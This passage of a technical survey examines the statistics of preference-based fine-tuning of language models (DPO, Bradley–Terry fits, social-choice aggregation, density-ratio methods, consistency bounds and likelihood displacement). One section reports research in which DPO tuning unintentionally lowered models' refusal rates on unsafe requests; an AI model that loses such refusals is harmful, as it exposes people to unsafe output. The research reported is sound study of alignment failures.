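More data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. The true preference for A over C is 73%. With 3,000 comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, a typical 95% interval for that preference runs from 78% to 82%. With 300,000, it runs from 79.4% to 79.8%.

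Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly if the winning response in each record comes from one source and the losing response from another, independently given the prompt. The reward is then log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the two sources' probabilities for the response. A developer can arrange this by using a strong model to write all the winners and a weak one to write all the losers. But the reward then measures how much more likely the strong model was than the weak one to write a given text, so it also reflects any habits of phrasing that have nothing to do with quality. A perfect fit to the formula is therefore not evidence that the reward measures what the developer cares about.

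### A policy class that is too small

DPO fits rewards of the form β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], so the rewards it can represent depend on the policies the network can represent. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so DPO cannot represent most reward functions. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows in Proposition 1 that when the true rewards are among those it cannot represent, DPO converges to the closest rewards it can, with distance again weighted by comparison counts.

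Their Proposition 3 gives an example in which the closest rewards produce a bad policy. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is the best. The reference policy gives each of them a probability of one third, and the policy has a single parameter θ:

π_θ = (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) / (1 + e^θ + e^(−θ)).

Raising θ moves probability from response 2 to response 1. Up to a shared constant, DPO can only represent rewards of the form (βθ, −βθ, 0), so response 3's reward is always halfway between the other two, even though its true reward is the lowest of the three.

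Write u for βθ and n_ij for the number of comparisons between responses i and j. Setting the derivative of DPO's loss to zero gives

2n₁₂[σ(2u) − σ(−1)] + n₁₃[σ(u) − σ(1)] + n₂₃[σ(u) − σ(−2)] = 0.

Each bracket is the difference between a fitted preference probability and the true one. Comparisons between responses 1 and 2 pull u towards −½, and those between 2 and 3 pull it towards −2. Either value would favour response 2, the best response. Comparisons between 1 and 3 pull u towards +1, because response 1 is better than response 3 and this policy can represent that only by raising θ, which takes probability away from response 2.

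Gopalan and colleagues let comparisons between 1 and 3 dominate. With β = 1, the limits are as follows.

| Policy | θ | Probability of the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, 98% of comparisons between responses 1 and 3, 1% for each other pair | 0.91 | 10% | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of comparisons | −0.43 | 48% | 2.17 |
| Correct reward model, then KL-penalised tuning of the same one-parameter policy | −1.00 | 67% | 2.42 |

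With the unbalanced data, DPO reverses the order of the top two responses and leaves the policy worse than before tuning. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, there are infinitely many of them, and the optimiser finds the true minimum, so noise does not cause the reversal. Poor coverage does not cause it either, because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. If the other two pairs are equally common, θ has the wrong sign once comparisons between 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the data, so the imbalance need not be as extreme as 98%.

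The example depends on departing from the usual assumption that both responses in each comparison are independent draws from the reference policy. Under that assumption, all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve the policy. The same holds more generally when reward gaps are small and β is large, because the weight on each pair is then the product of the two responses' reference probabilities. With those weights, DPO's closest fit has the same parameters as the KL-penalised policy, to first order. Developers therefore have some protection if they sample comparisons from the reference policy, but may not if they download a dataset. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) describes a version of the UltraFeedback dataset that pairs the highest-scoring of four responses with a random one, so it never compares two of the lower-scoring responses with each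 other.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives every response in the data an extra adjustable number and adds it to the reward that the policy implies. A penalty confines these numbers to directions that do not affect the best policy, to first order. In the example, the true rewards split into

(2, 3, 1) = (−½, ½, 0) + (2½, 2½, 1).

The extra numbers absorb the second part and the policy fits the first, which gives θ = −0.5/β regardless of the comparison counts. Proposition 9 guarantees that the result matches the KL-penalised policy when β is large enough. At β = 1, AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only half as far as it should. The two-step route gets the right answer here because its reward model can represent any three rewards, but a real reward model is also limited in what it can represent.

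### Preferences that no reward can represent

A larger network can reduce the kind of error that Gopalan and colleagues describe, but not the error that remains when preferences violate the triangle condition. Wills and colleagues measure the size of the violation with a quantity they call triangle-curl. Let f(y, y′) be the log-odds that annotators prefer y to y′. The curl of three responses is

f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁),

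and the triangle-curl I is the average squared curl when the three responses are independent draws for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model each f is a difference of two rewards, so the sum cancels. Wills and colleagues prove the converse as well: if I is zero, rewards exist that reproduce the preferences.

In the example with three preferences of 73%, the log-odds are about 1, 1 and −1, so the curl is 1. If A, B and C are equally likely, three draws are all different with probability 2/9. The curl is zero whenever a response repeats, so the triangle-curl is about 0.22.

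Their Theorem 9 turns this number into limits on DPO's loss. The best loss that any rewards in a given class can achieve exceeds the best possible loss by at most

(1/8) · (approximation error of the class) + I/24.

If all the true and fitted preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is also at least δ²I/6. Wills and colleagues show that the approximation error goes to zero as a network built from ReLUs, a standard type of unit, grows, while the terms in I do not change. In the example, with δ = 0.2, the lower and upper bounds are 0.0015 and 0.0093, and the best rewards have an excess loss of 0.0074, the lowest possible for any architecture that assigns each response a score.

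How much this affects the policy depends on the kind of violation. In the example, the best-fitting rewards still rank A above B and B above C, so the policy favours the right response, but by the wrong amount. If annotators instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time, the curl rises to 3. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting rewards are then all equal, and DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged, as it would if annotators had no preferences.

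### Annotators who miss the difference

Preferences can violate the triangle condition even if all annotators would agree on the rewards after careful thought. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models an annotator who notices some differences more easily than others. The log-odds of preferring one response to another are

default + attention × (difference in considered rewards),

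where the default covers influences such as order and format, and attention varies from pair to pair. If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, the Bradley–Terry model holds with rescaled rewards. If attention varies, it generally fails.

Suppose the considered rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. C's flaw is obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A, perhaps because A and C share a style. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair is compared equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks B first and predicts that A beats B only 47% of the time.

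The reversal follows from the equation that defines the maximum-likelihood fit. For every response i,

Σ_j n_ij σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j n_ij p_ij,

where p_ij is the true probability that i beats j. The fitted number of wins has to equal the actual number. When every pair is equally common, a response with a higher reward has more fitted wins, so the rewards rank responses by the share of comparisons they win. B wins 64% on average and A wins 60%, because B's easy victories over C count in its favour.

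A more flexible reward model would not recover the considered rewards, because the labels do not determine them. A preference of 60% corresponds to log-odds of about 0.4. This could come from a reward difference of 0.4 with full attention, a difference of 4 with an attention of 0.1, or a response that is worse by 1 but looks better by 1.4. Xing's Proposition 3 shows that all such explanations fit the labels equally well. Even when the default is zero, low attention increases the number of labels needed to learn which response is better. For small reward differences, reducing attention from 1 to 0.1 multiplies that number by about 100, and with zero attention no number of labels is enough.

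To look for such violations, Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena on 74 pairs of language models, leaving out ties. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the log-odds' weighted sum of squares. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, this share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in less than 1% of simulations. The violation is probably real but small. After a correction for sampling noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. Xing doesn't attribute the violation to attention, since pooling votes over different prompts and users can also create cycles. The analysis also compares whole models. Preferences between single responses to one prompt could violate the formula by more, because cycles that run in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel when averaged.

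### Pooled votes and the Borda count

Disagreement between annotators causes a related problem. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate it with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue is the majority's first choice and beats each other colour by three votes to two.

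A Borda count gives each colour two points for every first place and one for every second place. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues use this theorem. It follows from the equation for the number of wins, because each Borda point is a win over one other colour on one person's ballot.

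If the five people compare every pair equally often, red's fitted reward is about 0.3 higher than blue's. Tuning magnifies this small difference. With a reference policy that gives each colour a probability of one third and β = 0.1, the tuned policy answers red 95% of the time and blue 5%. More labels from the same five people would only bring the policy closer to these figures.

The result also depends on the reference policy. When both responses in each comparison are sampled from π_ref, a flexible reward model ranks responses by their win rate against π_ref. Red has a higher win rate than blue if π_ref answers green more than 20% of the time, and a lower one otherwise. Social choice theorists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the ranking of red and blue depends on how often π_ref answers green, which is nobody's first choice.

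Xu and colleagues' doubly robust method does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but the winner is the same, because red also has the highest win rate against a uniform reference policy. The method is consistent and converges to the Borda winner in this case.

There is a case for that outcome, since red is nobody's last choice, while two of the five people put blue last. Suppose a first choice is worth 1 and a last choice 0. If a second choice is worth 0.9, red gives the group an average of 0.94 and blue gives 0.6. If a second choice is worth only 0.1, red's average falls to 0.46 and blue is better. The Borda count assumes equal steps between ranks, which is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows how strong the preferences are. Also, if the Borda count picks the same winner in two separate groups of voters, it picks that winner for the combined group too. Peyton Young showed in 1975 that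 deterministic rules which always elect the option that beats all others head to head can fail this test. Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that scoring rules such as Borda have desirable properties and that any choice of rule involves a trade-off.

They prefer a different target, the maximal lottery, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time in head-to-head votes. In the example it answers blue, and for three people whose rankings form a cycle it gives each colour a probability of one third. They prove that Nash learning from human feedback, a family of methods, approximates this policy. Whether a compromise or a majority winner is better probably depends on the prompt. Averaging seems sensible for the tone of an email, but much less so when three annotators have checked a fact and two have not.

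### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

When each record has only one anonymous label, a developer generally can't identify the groups behind the votes and treat them separately. Suppose annotators choose A over B 50% of the time. Half of them may always prefer A and half always prefer B. Everyone may be wavering and would answer differently tomorrow. Or everyone may think the responses are equally good and pick one only because they have to. All three situations produce the same distribution of labels, however many the developer collects.

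*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows which extra data would separate these cases. Asking the same person twice reveals whether the disagreement persists, and letting people abstain reveals how many choices are forced. Without both kinds of data, a developer cannot justify treating disagreement as noise to remove or as a reason to personalise the model.

The distinction matters even for a developer who wants a single policy with the highest average reward. Suppose 60% of annotators favour A with a reward gap of 2, and 40% favour B with a gap of 4. B's average reward is higher by 0.4. But the first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second chooses it 2% of the time, so A wins about 54% of the pooled comparisons, and DPO favours A. The error arises because a strong preference and a moderate one produce nearly the same labels.

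One way to correct DPO would be to estimate how much the reward gap varies between annotators. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no M-estimator can do this consistently from anonymous labels. M-estimators minimise an average loss over the records, and they include maximum likelihood and DPO. The paper also shows that two labels from the same person are enough to estimate this variance. Recovering the full distribution of preferences requires more information. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise labels cannot identify hidden annotator types, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

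Strong assumptions about the annotators can sometimes replace extra data. The 2023 paper *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* gives a toy example of two annotators with strong, opposed preferences. A single-annotator model matches neither. A different model separates the two without data on who gave which label, but the same approach failed in a larger experiment.

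### A target without a preference model

Higuchi and Suzuki's method, direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), uses single responses that an annotator has marked as preferred or unpreferred, instead of pairwise preferences. Preferred responses to a prompt x have the distribution p⁺(y | x), and unpreferred ones have the distribution p⁻(y | x). The policy is meant to converge to p⁺, which they call the true preferred distribution.

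The main assumption is that the reference policy is a mixture of the two,

π_ref = αp⁺ + (1 − α)p⁻,

with the same share α of preferred responses for every prompt. Rearranging gives

p⁻/p⁺ = (π_ref/p⁺ − α)/(1 − α).

DDRO substitutes the policy π_θ for p⁺ on the right-hand side, which gives a model of the ratio p⁻/p⁺, and trains that model as a classifier to distinguish preferred responses from unpreferred ones. With unlimited data and a large enough policy class, the best classifier has the correct ratio, and p⁺ is the only policy that produces it. The proof doesn't depend on how annotators compare two responses, so cycles and disagreements in their preferences cannot invalidate it.

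Higuchi and Suzuki's Theorem 4.1 bounds the average squared difference between the learned policy's probabilities and those of p⁺. If the policy class contains p⁺ and conditions that keep the ratios bounded hold, the difference shrinks like 1/√n. But the bound contains a factor of 1/m², where m is the smallest positive probability that p⁺ gives to any response. For texts of 200 tokens, m could easily be 10^(−80), which makes the factor 10^160.

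The problem also arises in practice, because the ratio p⁻/p⁺ becomes huge for responses that annotators rarely prefer. Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient during training, which made the original loss too unstable to use. They made it usable by passing each record's loss through a function that flattens large values. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that the consistency theorem does not apply to the altered loss.

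Takahashi and colleagues' own method, RDRO, instead models the ratio p⁺/π_ref, which cannot exceed 1/α because π_ref contains a share α of p⁺. Training classifies responses as either preferred or drawn from the mixture. Each record contributes the gradient of the policy's log-probability multiplied by a weight that has a fixed limit. Their Theorem 3.1 has the same dependence on n as the theorem for DDRO but without the factor 1/m².

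Two features of the new theorem limit what it establishes for long texts. First, it measures error by the average squared difference between probabilities, which is tiny for almost any two policies that spread their probability over many texts. If neither policy gives any response a probability above 10^(−10), the measure is at most 10^(−20), even if the policies never give the same response. Second, it places a condition on the loss. With the logistic loss that Takahashi and colleagues use, the constants in the bound are finite only if π_θ/π_ref stays between two fixed positive limits for every policy in the class. This amounts to a coverage condition, which they do not state for the logistic case.

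### Whether the preferred distribution is worth matching

The phrase "true preferred distribution" suggests an ideal set of answers. Under the mixture assumption it has a more modest meaning. By Bayes' rule,

p⁺(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · P(preferred | x, y) / P(preferred | x).

A policy that matches p⁺ behaves as if it drew responses from the reference policy until an annotator approved one. If two responses are equally likely under π_ref, and annotators approve of one 90% of the time and the other 60%, p⁺ gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The average approval rate rises from 75% to 78%, although always giving the first response would reach 90%.

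The formula also shows that p⁺ is the kind of KL-penalised optimum that DPO targets, with the log of the approval probability as the reward and β fixed at 1. DDRO and RDRO therefore remove the preference model partly by making a choice that other methods leave to the developer. The choice is cautious because no response can become more than 1/α times as likely as it was before tuning, which preserves much of the variety in the reference policy.

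The drawback is that p⁺ still includes bad responses. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and annotators mark it as preferred 20% of the time, compared with 80% for the harmless answers. Then p⁺ gives the harmful answer 2.7% of the time, and a consistent method will converge to that rate. Tuning a second time, with new labels on the new policy's responses, would reduce it to about 0.7%.

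Pairwise data has a similar ceiling. One of Takahashi and colleagues' datasets consists of compared pairs split into single responses, with the winner marked as preferred and the loser as unpreferred. If both responses in each pair had come from the reference policy, α would be one half, and p⁺ would be the policy that draws two responses and returns the one an annotator prefers. That policy's win rate against the reference can't exceed two thirds, even if some responses would beat almost all others. But the responses in these datasets came from other models, so the mixture assumption doesn't describe the reference policies that Takahashi and colleagues tuned.

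Using the wrong α moves the limit away from p⁺, but does not necessarily make it worse. In the example with approval rates of 90% and 60%, the correct α is 0.75. If the developer uses 0.5 instead, RDRO converges to a policy that gives the better response 68% of the time rather than 60%. The estimate is inconsistent for p⁺, but annotators would approve of the policy's responses more often. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the approval rate probably varies between prompts, which a single α cannot capture. They also report that changing α did little harm in their tests.

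Like a win rate, p⁺ depends on the annotators, and Takahashi and colleagues say that "true human preference" does not mean a preference that all humans share. In one of their datasets, the annotator was GPT-3.5-turbo. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether even human labels record preferences, since people often answer survey questions on which they have no settled view. They measured how consistently annotators answered in two datasets of human judgments. Excluding the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers expect the problem to be smaller when one response is clearly better than the other, and larger for questions about values. A method that converges to p⁺ would converge to different policies before and after that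 exclusion, and its consistency theorem would hold in both cases.

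## Theorems on whether the training loss tracks the right error

A method can converge to the policy with the lowest loss and still do badly on the error a developer cares about. DPO minimises the logistic loss as a substitute for the share of pairs ranked wrongly. Training can't minimise that share directly because a small change to a network's parameters usually changes no ranking, so the gradient is zero. Two 2026 papers seem to disagree about whether this substitute is reliable. Wills and colleagues prove that a low enough logistic loss guarantees accurate rankings, while Mohri and Zhong prove that for typical neural networks no standard loss gives a meaningful guarantee.

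Both results concern the score difference

d = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − β log[π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)].

DPO predicts that annotators prefer y to y′ with probability σ(d), so the sign of d is its ranking of the pair.

### Why a low loss implies accurate rankings

In these terms, contextual preference accuracy is the average over pairs of

g · 1{d > 0} + (1 − g) · 1{d < 0} + ½ · 1{d = 0},

where g is the probability that an annotator prefers y. Siding with the majority on every pair gives the highest possible value. Any function that minimises the population loss also reaches this value, a property called Fisher consistency, because on each pair the expected loss is lowest when σ(d) = g, and d is then positive exactly when most annotators prefer y.

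Theorem 4 of Wills and colleagues is the bound given earlier, that accuracy falls short by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. The proof starts with a single pair, where the excess loss is the KL divergence between the true probability g and the prediction q = σ(d). By Pinsker's inequality, |g − q| is at most the square root of half that divergence. A wrong ranking lowers accuracy by |2g − 1|, which is at most 2|g − q| because g and q lie on opposite sides of one half. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound for one pair, and Jensen's inequality extends it to the average.

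The bound is almost exact when annotators are closely divided. If 60% of them prefer y and the policy very slightly favours y′, the excess loss is 0.0201. The bound on the shortfall is then 0.2007, and the true shortfall is 0.2.

The excess loss is hard to measure, however, because it depends on how much annotators disagree. Before training, π equals π_ref, so every d is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If annotators split 70–30 on every pair, no function can achieve a loss below 0.611. The untrained policy's accuracy is 0.5, which is 0.2 short of the best possible. Theorem 4 guarantees higher accuracy than this only once the loss falls below 0.631, about three quarters of the way from its starting value to the minimum.

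Theorem 12, a finite-sample version, adds terms for the network's limited capacity, its complexity, violations of the triangle condition and random variation in the sample. If the network keeps all scores between −1 and 1, the sampling variation term alone allows a shortfall of 34 percentage points with 10,000 comparisons at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 1.3 million comparisons.

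### A pair that the network can barely separate

Mohri and Zhong ask for a kind of guarantee called an H-consistency bound. Under such a bound, a function's excess ranking error over the best in the restricted class H is at most Γ(its excess loss over the best in H), where Γ is the same function for every data distribution. Both excesses include a correction called the minimisability gap, which is zero when the data consist of a single pair.

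Their Theorem 4.3 assumes that H contains the zero function, which corresponds to leaving the reference policy unchanged, and that for any pair, H contains a function that ranks it correctly. It also assumes what they call equicontinuity, which means that for every ε > 0, some prompt has two different responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every function in H. Any Γ that is continuous at zero must then be at least 1 everywhere. Because a ranking error can't exceed 1, the bound gives no information about it.

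The proof uses data with only one pair of responses, and annotators always prefer the second. Suppose no function in H can separate the two scores by more than 0.01.

| Function | Loss | Excess over the best in H | Excess over the best of all functions | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the right response by 0.01 | 0.688 | 0 | 0.688 | Right |
| Zero function | 0.693 | 0.005 | 0.693 | Tie, counted as wrong |
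| Favours the wrong response by 0.01 | 0.698 | 0.010 | 0.698 | Wrong |

The zero function has nearly the best loss in H but a ranking error of 1. Replacing 0.01 with a small enough number brings its loss as close to the best in H as we like, while its error stays at 1. The error is 1 partly because Mohri and Zhong count a tie as a choice of the first response, but the last row shows that the argument also works without ties.

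The fourth column reconciles the two theorems. Wills and colleagues measure excess loss against all possible functions, the best of which separates the pair completely and has a loss of zero. The zero function's excess loss is therefore 0.693, for which Theorem 4 allows a shortfall of up to 1.18. This bound places no restriction on the shortfall, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) shows more generally that when H contains every function, the minimisability gaps vanish and an H-consistency bound implies classical consistency.

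In a plain-language summary, Mohri and Zhong write that a model can "appear to perform perfectly on the surrogate" and still rank responses incorrectly. This is true only if "perfectly" means as well as any model in its class can. Every wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.693, so the share of such pairs is at most the average loss divided by 0.693, and it would go to zero if the loss did.

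Language models also probably do not meet the theorem's assumptions exactly. *Ranking with Abstention* (2023) contains an earlier version of the result for items that can be arbitrarily close together in a continuous space. There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so if H can rank every pair correctly, there is a smallest separation that it can achieve on all of them, and equicontinuity fails for any ε below that. It also fails if a network can multiply all its scores by any constant. A milder form of the problem remains, because a network that can barely separate two responses can misrank them with almost no increase in loss. Such errors do little harm when the responses are paraphrases, but they matter when two long answers differ only in the dose of a drug.

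### What a margin adds and what it costs

Mohri and Zhong address this by requiring a margin γ between the scores. If every function in H separates every pair by at least γ, and H contains functions that achieve exactly this separation in each direction, the excess ranking error is at most the excess loss divided by γ, apart from the minimisability gaps. (γ is on the same scale as d, which already includes β.) With γ = 1, an excess loss of 0.01 then guarantees a ranking error within one percentage point of the best in H. But if a continuous network prefers y on one prompt and y′ on another, the score difference must pass through zero somewhere in between. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that a strict margin is therefore too restrictive for neural networks.

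Their practical version puts the margin in the loss. When annotators prefer y, the loss becomes log(1 + e^(γ−d)), so a wrongly ranked pair costs at least log(1 + e^γ). Leaving out the minimisability gaps, Theorem 6.2 gives

excess ranking error ≤ (excess shifted loss)/log(1 + e^γ) + A_γ.

A_γ is the penalty for requiring a margin. It equals the average over pairs of the lowest shifted loss that H can achieve on each pair, divided by log(1 + e^γ), minus the lowest achievable ranking error.

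In the example that motivated the margin, the bound still allows an error of 1 after the margin is added. On the pair that H can separate by only 0.01, A_γ is 0.994 with γ = 1, and the same formula gives 0.993 with no margin.

Disagreement among annotators keeps A_γ large even for a network with unlimited capacity. Mohri and Zhong prove that A_γ vanishes if the network can scale up its scores and rank every pair perfectly, which requires annotators to agree on every pair. If annotators split 70–30 on every pair, A_γ is at least 0.3 for any margin γ and 0.54 for γ = 1. The excess error cannot exceed 0.4, so the bound with γ = 1 is useless. Theorem 4 of Wills and colleagues still works in this case, provided the network can approach the lowest loss any function can achieve.

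A margin also changes what the method converges to. When preferences between two responses split 70–30, the ordinary logistic loss is lowest at d = 0.85, the true log-odds. With γ = 1, the shifted loss is lowest at d = 1.43. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the policy's odds between the two responses by about 340. A method with a margin is therefore generally inconsistent for the policy that DPO targets, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

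### Experiments with margins

Mohri and Zhong's method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), sets the margin in proportion to how much the two responses differ in meaning. They compared it with DPO and SimPO, a variant that uses a fixed margin and no reference policy. The table shows the share of test pairs ranked correctly, averaged over five runs, for Llama-3-8B tuned on UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B tuned on DPO-Mix-7k.

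| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, dissimilar responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, dissimilar responses | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, similar responses | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The gains are small except on the most ambiguous pairs. A reward model gave SA-DPO's response a higher score than DPO's on 58.5% of 200 new prompts, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 65%.

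Another test is harder to reconcile with the theory. Mohri and Zhong trained on 100 pairs of near-synonyms, for which SA-DPO is meant to relax the demand for separation. SA-DPO instead separated them much more than DPO did, with a final score difference of about 6.3, compared with about 1.7 for DPO. Mohri and Zhong present SA-DPO's lower final loss, 0.003 compared with 0.17, as a success.

### Accurate rankings and likely responses

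A guarantee about rankings weakens when converted into one about the policy. Kallus describes a chain of results in which an excess loss of e gives a ranking error of order √e and an error in the policy's index of order e^(1/4). Halving the index error then means reducing the excess loss by a factor of 16.

Contextual preference accuracy also measures a change from the reference policy, so it can be high even when the preferred response is still less likely than the other. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.6, and tuning changes these to 0.2 and 0.5. The pair counts as correct, although the tuned policy still produces the other response more than twice as often.

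Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, studied the stricter measure, whether π(y_w | x) is at least π(y_l | x). Let c be log[π_ref(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)], which is positive when the reference policy makes the rejected response more likely. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that tuning corrects the order exactly when DPO's loss on that pair falls to log(1 + e^(−βc)) or below. With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.13 for c = 20 and 0.00005 for c = 100, and gaps of this size can easily arise between long responses. Even perfect optimisation would not always correct the order. If 70% of annotators prefer y_w, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 still makes y_l more likely whenever c is above 8.5.

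Three models were tuned on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. In one of them, Pythia 2.8B, the win rate and the stricter accuracy rose together early in training. Later the win rate fell while the accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling.

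### When preferred responses lose probability

DPO's loss depends on the two responses' probabilities only through their ratio, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reference policy assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data contain a single comparison, in which B beats A. One tuned policy might assign them 0.12, 0.58 and 0.30, and another 0.04, 0.20 and 0.76. Both make B about five times as likely as A, so they have essentially the same loss and both rank the pair correctly. But the second mostly produces C, which isn't in the comparison data.

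With enough comparisons involving C, the data would rule out one of these policies, but real datasets usually have only two responses per prompt. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO's loss also corresponds to a different tuning problem, in which the penalty covers only responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, every solution to that problem cuts each response in the dataset to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. This happens because each response's penalty has the form t log t, where t is its probability relative to the reference, and t log t is lowest at t = 1/e. Training need not end at such a solution, but the loss does not rule it out.

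*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a large fall of this kind. Over 1,000 passes through 100 comparisons, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected responses fell from −259 to −437.

The consequences depend on which responses gain the lost probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the effect likelihood displacement. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. They attribute this to the update following the difference between the two words' internal representations. What "No" and "Never" have in common largely cancels, and the remaining direction can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep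 Learning* (2025) describes another mechanism, in which pushing down an already unlikely response concentrates probability on whatever was already most likely.

Razin and colleagues then tried to tune two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. As DPO's loss fell, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two responses had the least similar internal representations prevented the drop. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical problem for methods like DPO.

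A fall in probability can also be harmless. Im and colleagues found that much of it comes from a few tokens. After DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10. That drop alone makes the exact response about 22,000 times less likely, but the policy may still give a nearly identical answer with a different word in that place. They added a penalty for changing the two responses' combined probability, adjusted for length. This reduced the displacement and, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of response quality, by more than 20% in relative terms.

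## Experiments with known answers and with real language models

Nobody knows the best possible policy for real human preferences or can measure how far a tuned model is from it. Some researchers therefore use made-up preferences. They choose a reward function, generate labels from it, and check whether a method recovers the known answer. Others tune language models on preference datasets and use a judge, usually another language model, to decide which responses are better.

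### Estimating a known win rate

Xu and colleagues tested their doubly robust estimator of the win rate on film reviews. Their reference policy was GPT-Neo, a 125-million-parameter model, which they fine-tuned on 25,000 IMDb reviews and used to complete reviews from their first five words. A sentiment classifier scored each review by the log-odds that it was positive, and they used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores into random preference labels. They tuned a second policy with DPO and had both policies complete 25,000 new reviews, which gave a true win rate of 0.681.

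The estimator had to recover this number using only labels on the reference policy's reviews. For the correct nuisance models, Xu and colleagues used the formula that generated the labels and the policy that generated the reviews. The wrong reference policy was GPT-Neo before fine-tuning, and the wrong preference model was a random number between 0 and 1. They averaged the results over 500 repetitions. With both models correct, the squared error was close to zero by 1,500 records. With only one correct, it fell substantially. With both wrong, it stayed much higher and improved little beyond 800 records.

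They repeated the test with a model of seven billion parameters. The table gives the square roots of the mean squared errors.

| Nuisance models | 500 records | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

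In the top row, six times as much data divides the error by 2.4, which is close to the root-n rate. With the wrong reference policy, the error keeps falling, as the theory predicts, but at 3,000 records it is 4.6 times as large as in the top row. At the root-n rate, reducing it to the top row's level would take about 21 times as many labels.

With the wrong preference model, the error levels off. A curve fitted to the four squared errors suggests that about 0.12 would remain with unlimited data, although the theorem implies that the estimate is consistent in this case. The likely cause is the fixed cap on the probability ratios, which leaves some of the preference model's bias in the estimate. The theorem doesn't include the cap, so this result doesn't refute it, but the experiment used the capped version.

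Random numbers are also an unusual choice for a wrong preference model. They average 0.5 for every pair, so they favour no kind of response. A real preference model might favour long reviews, and a policy tuned on it would then write longer ones, so the model's errors would affect the very responses for which the estimator needs accuracy. The test also uses nuisance models that are either exact or badly wrong, so it provides little evidence about the efficiency theorem, which concerns models that both improve slowly as data accumulate.

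Ye and colleagues ran a similar film-review test of VRPO, their method for reducing noise in training. The tuned policy's average reward, which could be at most 1, was about 0.95 when both auxiliary models were correct, between 0.8 and 0.95 when one was correct, and below 0.8 when neither was.

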